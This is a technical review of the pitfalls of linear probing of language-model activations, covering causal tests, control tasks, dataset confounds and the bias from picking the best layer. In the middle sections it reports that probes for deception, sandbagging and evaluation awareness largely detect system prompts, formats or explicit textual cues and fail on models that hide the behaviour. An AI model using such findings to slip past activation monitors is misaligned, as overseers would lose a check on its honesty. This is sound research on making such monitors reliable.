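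To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured the effect on the model's performance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), Sharma, Dawes and Raval ran such a test on small transformers trained to continue strings of nested brackets. On harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the probe's directions did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, while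 blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 0.014.

Even so, the model may have used depth. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes and found that the decoded directions helped to direct it. A removal test with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. The models Sharma and colleagues studied also had only two layers.

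Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into thousands of features, to compare the features most aligned with a truth probe with those that most affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. Removing features from both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

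The gap was smaller, at 12.2% of answers against 8.5%, when they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because they selected the shared features for their effect on the output. But the features most aligned with the probe had little effect by themselves, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on. This is a serious problem for explaining how the model works, but it matters less for a monitor, which can work well on a signal the model never uses if that signal is still there in new data.

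### What a rising layer curve means

Layer curves often rise with depth, which looks as if the model were gathering information about the concept. For the input as a whole this is impossible. The model computes its activations from the text alone, and processing can lose information but cannot create it. If $T$ is the label, $S$ the text and $X^{l}$ the activations of all its tokens after layer $l$, then

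$$I(T; X^{l}) \le I(T; S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that the two sides are equal if different texts always produce different activations, because one could then recover the text from the activations. A perfect probe with unlimited training data would have a flat layer curve.

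A linear probe's AUROC rises at layers where the model rearranges information into a form that a weighted sum can capture. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. The probe predicted the overall sentiment of phrases such as "wonderful", "not wonderful", "terrible" and "not terrible" from activations averaged over tokens. At layer 0, which consists of the raw embeddings, the average already includes both words of "not terrible", but a linear probe can only add up what each word contributes.

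Suppose "wonderful" adds $a$ to the score, "terrible" adds $b$ and "not" adds $n$. If we ignore the small effect of length, the positive phrases score $a$ and $b+n$, and the negative ones score $b$ and $a+n$. "Wonderful" outranks "terrible" only if $a > b$, while "not terrible" outranks "not wonderful" only if $b > a$. "Wonderful" outranks "not wonderful" only if $n < 0$, while "not terrible" outranks "terrible" only if $n > 0$. Whatever the weights, the probe gets two of the four pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.5.

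Leung measured accuracy instead of AUROC and found that it rose from exactly 0.500 at layer 0 to 0.73 at layer 4 and 1.000 at layer 8. The information was already present at layer 0, and the first eight layers made it linearly readable. The curve does not show which parts of those layers were responsible.

The inequality above applies to all the positions together, not to each one, so it doesn't limit a probe on a single token's activation. Attention can bring in information from other tokens, which is why Goel and colleagues' last-token probes improved so much after one layer. Sharma and colleagues located such a transfer by running their model on a corrupted string and replacing the activation at the closing bracket with the one from a clean run. The replacement corrected essentially none of the errors when made before the second layer's attention step, but all of them when made immediately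 after it.

A rise in a last-token curve can thus mean that attention has brought information to that position, that the model has made information already there easier to read, or both. A low score is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different last-token states, even after training. In principle, the whole prompt can be recovered from that one vector, but the differences between states may be too small for a probe to find with a few hundred examples. A low AUROC therefore shows only that this probe, with this much data, could not read the concept, which may still be present.

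### Comparisons that give a score its meaning

Belinkov asks whether a probing score of 87.8 is high or low, and what to compare it with. Researchers use several comparisons, each of which rules out a different mistake.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might do well by memorising parts of its training data. They probed ELMo, a language model built on a recurrent network, for parts of speech such as noun and verb, using a set of 45 tags. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. The model can't have learned arbitrary tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

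| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Nonlinear probe: accuracy | Nonlinear probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |

At the first layer, the two kinds of probe were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the nonlinear one also got 92.8% of the random tags right, against 71.2% for the linear one. The nonlinear probe could learn nearly anything, so its accuracy was poor evidence about ELMo. The control also changes the comparison between layers, because the first layer has 0.6 points more accuracy than the second but 5.4 points less selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer encoded grammar no better.

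The control is useful for interpreting a layer curve, which shows how easily a linear probe can read the concept at each layer. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise it. They argue that a researcher who wants to know how much information the activations contain should use the best probe available, however complex. They are right about that question, but they acknowledge that ease of reading is a separate matter, which nobody had defined properly.

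This control is harder to apply to whole texts, as Belinkov notes. A random tag for "dog" helps a probe whenever "dog" appears again, but a random label for a statement that appears only once doesn't help with held-out statements. The control's expected AUROC is then 0.5, so subtracting it adds no information. The control needs a feature that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position, in a study of activations copied from a model's written reasoning. The probes predicted which activations would let the model recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position.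 All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

Comparison with an untrained network helps avoid wrongly concluding that the model learned the concept during training. The last row of the table is for a network with random weights, applied to ELMo's word embeddings. Its linear probe was only 0.3 points less accurate than the one on ELMo's second layer, and its nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe with many weights can still identify the words. ELMo's second layer seems to add almost nothing to accuracy, but its much higher selectivity suggests that its probes depended less on recognising words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and several other methods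 can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

Probing the embedding layer tests whether the model had to compute the concept at all. Before the negation experiment, Leung probed for plain sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, with no sentiment words shared between the training and held-out prompts. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0, because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings. A control with shuffled labels didn't reveal this, because the probe was using a real signal rather than memorising. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) likewise found that a probe on Chameleon-7B separated two kinds of task perfectly at all 32 layers, and concluded that this gave no indication of where the model did anything.

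This comparison only works if the layer 0 probe's input includes the relevant words. If every prompt ends in the same token, a last-token probe's input doesn't include them, so its AUROC of 0.5 doesn't show that the words alone can't predict the label. Averaging the embeddings over all tokens gives a fairer baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a stricter comparison, which measures what a layer adds to a baseline such as the embeddings. One way to do this is to train a probe on both and compare it with a probe trained on the baseline alone.

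The last comparison is with a classifier trained only on the text, such as logistic regression on word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's AUROC doesn't show that the activations contain anything a reader of the text would miss. This is often the most important comparison for a monitor, because a text classifier takes less compute and doesn't require access to the model's activations. The result depends on which text the classifier is given. The activation at the end of an answer can contain information from the entire conversation, including instructions hidden from the user, so a classifier given only the answer is at a disadvantage.

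### When the dataset gives the label away

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell what a nearly perfect probe is detecting. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) asking for honest answers and once under one asking for false answers. The probe's task was to predict, from the last token of the answer, which instruction the model had received.

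In all four models, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers. A model has hardly begun to process a question at that depth, so Kumar suspected that the early probes were detecting the system prompt itself, and excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. The best remaining layers had AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000. In the smallest model, the best layer was layer 8 of 26, the first one allowed.

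Excluding early layers is a reasonable precaution, but it can't remove the confound. Later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so a probe at layer 27 may detect the same trace of the system prompt as a probe at layer 5. Kumar's results suggest that this happened. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive answers, the model failed to lie and still included the correct answer. If the probe had been detecting false answers, these cases should have lowered its score. For the 4B model, AUROC was 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones, and for the 27B model it was 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is operating under a deceptive prompt. That state might include something like an intention to deceive, but a probe that detected only the prompt would score the same.

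The study's text-only baseline probably received only the answers, in which case it couldn't test for the confound that Kumar was worried about. The two system prompts give away the label, so a classifier that received them would hardly have scored at chance, but the baseline's AUROC was between about 0.48 and 0.56. This low score made the probes seem far better than anything based on the text.

Kumar then added a style to both system prompts, such as answering like a pirate or a robot, and applied the original probes to the new answers. For the 27B model, mean AUROC over eight styles fell to 0.485. When the training data also included four of the styles, probes averaged 0.983 on the other four, which Kumar takes as evidence that narrow training data caused the failure. The layer seems to have mattered too. The 0.485 comes from layer 27 and the 0.983 from layer 34, where a probe trained without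 any styles already averaged about 0.92 on all eight. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on the original data, so the difference between them showed up only on the styled answers.

Other studies remove the suspected giveaway from the input and measure AUROC again. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Much of the input contained explicit evidence of the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or written reasoning that mentioned it. Filtering out those tokens lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. These models may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, but 0.51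 is close to chance, and a monitor of internal activations would be most useful for detecting sandbagging that the model doesn't mention.

Probes for malicious requests have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were 99–100% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts lost 63 to 81 points on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. The study attributes the original scores to trigger words and the phrasing of the requests. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. This is a reversal, although the paper presents it as a collapse. With a score that far below 0.5, the probe must usually have rated the malicious prompts as more benign than the benign ones.

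*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When the study varied prompt format separately from purpose, the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. Choosing the layer on separate validation data would not fix this problem. The test score could still be high, because format and purpose are confounded in both sets. In Kumar's data, even a layer picked at random from the last 70% of layers would have an AUROC above 0.996.

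Such a score is accurate, since the probe would do just as well on unlimited new data with the same confound, but calling it a deception score is a mistake. Selection optimism is a separate error in the number itself, and it can inflate the best layer's score even if the labels are flawless and the probe detects exactly what it is supposed to.

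## Why the best of many layers scores too high

A probe's true AUROC is the one it would have on unlimited new data of the same kind. Suppose the probes at layers 13 and 14 have true AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80. On a finite evaluation set, each probe will score a little above or below its true AUROC. For simplicity, assume that each error is +0.03 or −0.03 with equal probability, and that the two errors are independent. The four possible outcomes are then equally likely.

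| Error at layer 13 | Error at layer 14 | Observed scores | Layer picked | Its true AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.85 and 0.83 | 13 | 0.82 |
| +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.85 and 0.77 | 13 | 0.82 |
| −0.03 | +0.03 | 0.79 and 0.83 | 14 | 0.80 |
| −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.79 and 0.77 | 13 | 0.82 |

The best observed score averages 0.83, which is higher than either layer's true AUROC. The true AUROC of the picked layer averages 0.815, so its score is 0.015 too high on average. Each layer's errors average zero, so its score is unbiased by itself. Picking the higher score introduces the bias, because that score has a positive error in three outcomes out of four.

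### The general argument

For each layer $l$, let $\theta_l$ be the probe's true AUROC and $A_l = \theta_l + \varepsilon_l$ its observed AUROC on the evaluation data. If the researcher fitted the probe on separate examples, the sampling error $\varepsilon_l$ averages zero over repeated draws of the evaluation data. Let $l^*$ be the layer with the highest true AUROC and $\hat l$ the layer with the highest observed AUROC.

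On any evaluation set, the highest observed score is at least as high as the score of $l^*$, because $l^*$ is one of the candidates. Averaged over evaluation sets, the highest observed score must therefore be at least $\theta_{l^*}$. The picked layer's own true AUROC can never exceed $\theta_{l^*}$. Putting these together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\hat l}\big] \;\ge\; \theta_{l^*} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\theta_{\hat l}\big].$$

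The difference between the two ends is the selection optimism. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large at every layer. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the left-hand inequality and shows that the two sides are equal only if the truly best candidates always get the top score. For a layer curve, this means one layer must be so far ahead that sampling error never changes which layer scores highest.

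Statisticians and economists call this effect the winner's curse. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 life outcomes. To avoid this bias, they used different samples to pick the best procedure and to score it.

### Thirty-two layers with no signal

The bias is easiest to calculate when no layer has any information about the concept, so every true AUROC is 0.5. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the standard error of each score is 0.058. The errors are close to normal, and the highest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.07. If 32 layers have independent errors, the best one will therefore score 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 on average, or about 0.62.

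In practice, the errors are not independent, because every layer's probe scores the same examples. A simple way to allow for this is to split each error into a part that all layers share and a part that belongs to one layer:

$$\varepsilon_l = \text{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\;c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_l\right),$$

where $c$ and the $u_l$ are independent standard normal variables and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two layers' errors. The shared part moves the whole layer curve up or down. It averages zero and has no influence on which layer comes first, so the bias comes only from the layers' own parts:

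$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_l A_l\Big] = 0.5 + 2.07\,\text{SE}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the last factor is 0.316, which cuts the bias by about two-thirds.

| Positives and negatives | Expected peak, independent errors | Expected peak, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.620 | 0.538 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.538 | 0.512 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.512 | 0.504 |

The value of 0.9 is an illustration, and real correlations will vary between pairs of layers. Scores also vary a lot around the averages. With a correlation of 0.9, all 32 layers score below 0.5 on about one evaluation set in four, because their shared error is negative enough. A best-layer score can therefore be too low in a particular study, even though it is too high on average.

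### Cross-validation has the same problem

Researchers with little data often compute a cross-validated AUROC for every layer and report the highest. Each example gets its score from a probe that never trained on it, but the researchers still use every example to choose the layer. The reported score is therefore the maximum of 32 noisy numbers, which tends to be too high.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the resulting bias on at least 1,000 simulated gene-expression datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise. On each dataset, they tried many settings of a classifier's tuning parameters and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. They then trained the classifier with that setting on all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new samples.

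The best setting for a shrunken centroids classifier had an average cross-validated error of 37.8%, and the best setting for a support vector machine had an average of 41.7%. Both classifiers got 50% of the new samples wrong, which is no better than guessing. For each classifier, the cross-validated estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low on over a fifth of the datasets. Choosing the tuning parameters here corresponds to choosing the layer for a probe.

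Varma and Simon explain the result with a short calculation. Suppose that $K$ settings have the same true error and that each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that the lowest estimate is too low is then $1-(1/2)^K$, or 97% for five settings. This assumes independent estimates. For the 32 layers, whose errors are correlated at 0.9, the chance that the peak is too high is about 75%.

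Pure noise is an extreme case, but Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied data with real signal in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. On 13 standard benchmarks, they compared two ways of evaluating a classifier with two tuning parameters. In one, they tuned the parameters once on all the data, then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those values fixed. In the other, they repeated the tuning inside each fold, using only that fold's training data.

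Outside tuning, which uses all the data, gave a lower error rate than inside tuning on all 13 benchmarks, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. The bias was largest on the breast cancer benchmark, where the error rate was 26.3% with outside tuning and 27.5% with inside tuning. Cawley and Talbot also evaluated three classifiers properly on that benchmark, and the best and worst differed by about 0.2 points, much less than the 1.2-point bias. On most of the other benchmarks, the bias was below 0.4 points.

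A cross-validated score is harmless if the researcher uses it only to choose the layer, as McKenzie and colleagues did. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also chooses among 32 layers this way and reports scores only from separate evaluation sets.

### What makes the bias larger

In the formula for the expected peak, optimism grows with the standard error, so it is largest for small evaluation sets. The number of rows can overstate how much independent data a set contains. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units if the goal is to predict for new people. Similarly, an evaluation set with 500 positive prompts might consist of ten rewordings each of 50 prompts. If the probe gives all the rewordings of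 a prompt nearly the same score, and the negative examples have the same structure, the optimism will be closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

Near-tied layers also increase the bias. A layer whose true AUROC is far below the best will almost never score highest, so it adds almost nothing to the bias. But a few close layers are enough to cause a substantial bias. The highest of eight independent standard normal draws averages 1.42, so eight equally good layers produce more than two-thirds as much bias as 32 would.

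Such plateaus are common. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the layer curve for Qwen3-4B has a broad plateau in its upper-middle layers and peaks at layer 23 with an AUROC of 0.726. The interval around that score, 0.708 to 0.745, overlaps those of most neighbouring layers, so layer 23 has no obvious lead, although a paired comparison might still show differences between some of these layers.

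Researchers usually vary more than the layer. Choosing among 32 layers, two pooling methods and five strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) means comparing 320 candidates. If their errors were independent, the factor of 2.07 would rise to about 2.9, so ten times as many candidates would add only about 40% to the bias. But the errors of a last-token probe and a mean-pooled probe may be less correlated than those of neighbouring layers, which would also add to the bias. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats preprocessing choices as settings to be tuned, and token position and pooling fit that description. Random seeds also count as candidates if the researcher keeps the best one, as do any unreported variants tried on the evaluation data.

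Choosing the sign of each layer's score on the evaluation data is particularly harmful when the layers' errors are correlated. Without sign flips, the shared error averages out because it lowers the whole curve as often as it raises it. If the researcher flips every AUROC below 0.5, a shared error in either direction increases the reported score. With 50 examples per class and a correlation of 0.9, flipping raises the expected peak from 0.54 to about 0.58.

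### Optimism and selection loss

Picking a layer from noisy scores can also lead the researcher to use a worse layer than necessary. The selection loss is the best layer's true AUROC minus the picked layer's. In the two-layer example, the researcher picks layer 14 one time in four and loses 0.02 in true AUROC each time, so the average loss is 0.005. The expected peak exceeds the best true AUROC by the optimism minus the average selection loss, which in the example is 0.015 − 0.005 = 0.01.

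Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define both quantities for the tuning of machine-learning systems, calling the optimism "meta-overfitting" and the loss "test regret". They argue that the loss matters more in tuning, where validation scores are used only to rank the options. That is reasonable for someone who just wants a good probe, but the optimism matters more directly to someone reading a published AUROC, because it makes the reported number too high.

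The optimism and the loss don't have to change together. In the example with no signal, no layer is worse than another, so the loss is zero, while the optimism is as large as the noise allows. If the researcher instead picks a layer on validation data and scores it on fresh data, the optimism is zero but the loss can still be positive. Van Hasselt proves that the expected score is then below the best layer's true AUROC whenever there is some chance of picking a worse layer, and that this shortfall can be larger than the overestimate from taking the maximum. For many common distributions, no method gives an unbiased estimate of the best candidate's true score. This matters less here, because whoever uses the probe will use the layer that the researcher picked, and fresh data give an unbiased score for that layer.

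Selection loss can be large when many parameters are tuned. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale parameter for all its inputs with a version that had a separate parameter for each input. The flexible version included the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not be worse. On the heart disease benchmark, which has 13 inputs, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion, but its test error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

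How much AUROC a probe loses when its layer is fixed in advance depends on how much AUROC varies across layers. Llorente-Saguer found flat curves in three of the four model families, so almost any layer would have worked. In Qwen2.5, the AUROC of probes that project activations onto a fitted direction fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Selecting the layer on validation data gave layer 22 in the instruction-tuned version, where the AUROC was 0.975. A probe fixed in advance at a middle layer of that model would have scored much lower.

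Researchers sometimes try to measure optimism by subtracting the test score of the validation-selected layer from the best test score. This mixes the two quantities. If $t$ is the test-selected layer and $v$ the validation-selected one, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_t - A_v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A_t - \theta_t]}_{\text{selection optimism}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_t - \theta_v]}_{\text{difference in true quality}}.$$

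In the two-layer example, suppose the validation set is so small that using it to select a layer is no better than picking at random. The validation-selected layer then has an average true AUROC of 0.81, and the gap is 0.83 − 0.81 = 0.02. Of this gap, 0.015 is optimism, and the other 0.005 arises because selecting on the validation data gives a worse layer on average than selecting on the test data. If the validation set were as informative as the test set, this second part would be zero and the gap would equal the optimism.

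*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports how much AUROC changed when probes trained on medical text in textbook language were tested on other registers, or styles of language. The average gap was 0.095 when the researchers picked the best layer for each register on the held-out data, and 0.160 when they picked a single layer using only textbook validation data. Some of the 0.065 difference may arise because picking layers on the held-out data made the smaller figure too optimistic. But a layer that works best on textbook language can also actually be worse for casual language, and the two averages aren't enough to separate these causes.

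### Effects on comparisons and on the peak's location

Picking the best layer on the evaluation data also biases claims about where a concept is easiest to read. Even if all 32 layers are equally good, one will score highest by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the scores will often form a smooth hump around that layer instead of an isolated spike. A smooth curve across layers is therefore not evidence that its peak is real.

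One way to check which layer is best is to repeat the choice on different parts of the data. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) chose the layer separately in each of 50 random splits, without using the test data. The choice was layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the remaining 21. The splits share most of their examples, so the choice would probably vary more across entirely new datasets. The results support a claim about a region of the network better than a claim about layer 30.

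Comparing the best of 32 layers' probe scores with the single score of a classifier trained on the text alone unfairly favors the probes. If the classifier and every layer's probe have a true AUROC of 0.9, and the errors in the layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best layer will beat the classifier by about 0.015 on average on a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. Comparing the best layer with a fixed layer has the same problem. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found that in 9 of 36 comparisons an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output but did worse than it once the layer was chosen on validation data.

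*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares the best layer with the last layer for detecting biased text in GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, which have 12 layers each. In the harder of two settings, the best layer's AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 points higher. The last layer was not the best in any of eight combinations of model and type of bias, but this is weak evidence that it is worse, because if all 12 layers were equally good, it would still miss first place in all eight about half the time. Layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of the eight, which is stronger evidence that the layers differ, because it would rarely happen by chance among equal layers.

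Picking the best layer also inflates the scores of deeper models more, because they have more layers to pick from. The highest of 16 independent standard normal draws averages 1.77, and the highest of 80 averages 2.43. With 50 examples per class and no signal, an 80-layer model's expected peak AUROC would be about 0.04 higher than a 16-layer model's if errors were independent across layers, or 0.01 higher if they were correlated at 0.9. The bias can also make a real difference between models look smaller, because standard errors shrink as AUROC approaches 1. If two 32-layer models have true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.98 at every layer, their expected peaks with 50 examples per class and errors correlated at 0.9 are about 0.921 and 0.989, so the gap narrows from 0.08 to 0.068.

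Biased scores can still rank models correctly if the bias is the same for all of them (Raschka, 2018, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*). However, the upward bias from selection often differs between models. Cawley and Talbot found that three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable over their 13 benchmarks under proper evaluation. When they evaluated one of the three with a common biased method, which tuned its settings on the first five divisions of the data and reused the median values for all divisions, it appeared significantly better than the other two. Applying the biased method to every classifier didn't fully solve the problem, because it inflated some classifiers' scores more than others.

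### Are neighbouring layers too similar for this to matter?

Each layer adds one update to the residual stream, so probes on different layers tend to make similar errors. This reduces the bias from picking the best of 32 layers. If the errors had a correlation of 0.99, the expected best AUROC with no signal and 50 examples per class would be only about 0.51.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which scores layers by a partial correlation instead of AUROC, describes the optimism from picking a layer as bounded, because layer profiles are smooth and the top three candidates differed by less than 0.015 in every model. But close scores show only that picking another of the top layers would have changed the result very little, not that the scores are close to the truth. In the no-signal example with 500 examples per class and independent errors, the top three layers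 are within about 0.012 of one another on average, yet the best is 0.038 too high. On a separate test split, the study's chosen layers scored lower than on the validation split in 9 of 12 models. Optimism would produce this pattern, although chance alone would give nine or more lower scores about 7% of the time.

High correlation between layers' errors also doesn't reduce false positives in a significance test. Suppose a model has 33 equally good layers, and a researcher uses DeLong's test to compare the highest-scoring of the first 32 with the last. Correlated errors shrink the highest-scoring layer's lead, but they shrink the standard error of the difference in the same proportion. If every pair of layers has the same correlation, then whatever that correlation is, the test will declare the highest-scoring layer significantly better about 26% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

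### Do large evaluation sets solve it?

The bias from picking the best layer shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so a large enough evaluation set makes its effect on the score negligible. If 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.98, their errors are correlated at 0.9, and the evaluation set has 500 independent examples per class, the bias is less than 0.003, which is too small to justify discarding the result.

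Results from other areas of machine learning are consistent with this. Schneider and colleagues report that, in a 2019 study, Fabris and Freitas found gaps between validation and test scores mainly on datasets with 1,000 observations or fewer. They also cite a 2019 study of Kaggle competitions in which Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though competitors repeatedly scored their models on the same public test set.

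But labelled concept datasets are often smaller than that, and many contain near-copies of the same problems. More data also does not lower the significance test's false-alarm rate. With 50,000 examples per class, the best of 32 equally good layers would lead the fixed layer by a tiny amount, but that lead would still test as significant about one time in four.

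## How large the inflation is when measured

Researchers can measure the inflation from picking the best layer on the evaluation data in two ways. They can compare the highest score with the score of a layer chosen on other data, but this gap also includes any real difference in quality between the two layers. Or they can score the selected layer's probe again on new data, where the drop in score is, on average, the inflation alone. Measured differences range from about 0.001 to 0.19, and all those above 0.1 come from one small dataset of brain recordings.

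### Six EEG encoders

That dataset is part of *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, an October 2026 audit of networks that process EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. These are not language models, but the probing method is the same. The researchers averaged the activations at each internal stage, fitted a logistic regression probe to them, and compared the stages. They tested five public encoders and one of their own, each with trained and random weights, on three benchmarks, which makes 36 cells.

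In each of the 36 cells, they subtracted the test score of the validation-selected layer from the highest test score of any layer. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. The median, calculated from the paper's figures, was 0.017, and the difference was zero in 10 cells.

| Benchmark | Test data (five-second windows) | Score | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
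| APAVA, Alzheimer's disease | 159 windows from 4 people | AUROC | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a, four imagined movements | 1,152 windows from 2 people | accuracy | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019, two imagined movements | 2,600 windows from people also in the training data | AUROC | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The small number of windows in APAVA does not fully explain its result. With about 80 windows per class, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.026 if the windows are independent. Picking the best of a dozen equally good layers would then inflate the score by about 0.04 if the layers' errors were independent, and by less if they were correlated. The average difference was almost twice as large, probably because windows from the same person resemble one another. For example, if the four people were two patients and two controls with the same number of windows each, and a probe gave all of a person's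 windows nearly the same score, ranking one patient below one control would lower the AUROC by 0.25.

APAVA's validation set has 157 windows, almost as many as its test set, so neither set should be much better for choosing a layer. Most of the 0.075 is therefore probably optimism. But all 12 APAVA cells use the same four test subjects, so they are closer to one measurement than to 12, and four other subjects might have given a very different average. Choosing the layer on validation data was also unstable. For the encoder LUNA, trained weights appeared better than random weights by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another, because validation scores were nearly tied and the runs selected different layers.

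The audit also tested how often an intermediate layer beats the output layer. In nine cells, the layer selected on test data appeared to beat the output layer, but the layer selected on validation data trailed it by more than 0.01. For the encoder LaBraM on APAVA, a lead of 0.068 became a deficit of 0.113. In four of the nine cells, the original lead was below 0.01, too small for most readers to have taken seriously.

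An intermediate peak remained in 11 cells, though sometimes much reduced. The lead for EEGPT on APAVA fell from 0.264 to 0.073. The largest remaining lead was 0.202, for the researchers' own encoder on Lee2019, which they had also used while developing it. The same encoder with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so the peak came mostly from the network's architecture, not training. These leads are subject to sampling error, so the smallest, 0.011 on APAVA, is weak evidence of a real peak.

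### Smaller differences in language models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found much smaller differences. They probed 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter or its length. Each of the 11 tasks had about 800 examples. They fitted probes at 12 evenly spaced layers and used three-fold cross-validation, keeping all examples of the same word in one fold.

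Each fold was scored using the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds. Averaged over the models, the highest cross-validated accuracy of any layer was between 0.001 and 0.019 above this held-out result, depending on the task.

Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this selection was not fully nested. Suppose the folds are A, B and C. The layer for A depends on accuracy on B and C, but the probe scored on B was trained on A and C. The examples in A therefore had some indirect influence on the choice of layer. The true optimism could differ somewhat from the measured values, although a large difference seems unlikely.

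They also checked whether deeper models gained more from picking the best layer. Across the tasks, the correlation between the gain and the number of layers ranged from −0.57 to +0.48, and most of the values were negative. This supports their comparison of models, but it doesn't show that depth adds no inflation when researchers probe every layer, because all 16 models had the same number of candidate layers. The main reason to expect more inflation in deeper models is that they have more layers to choose from, and the design removed that difference.

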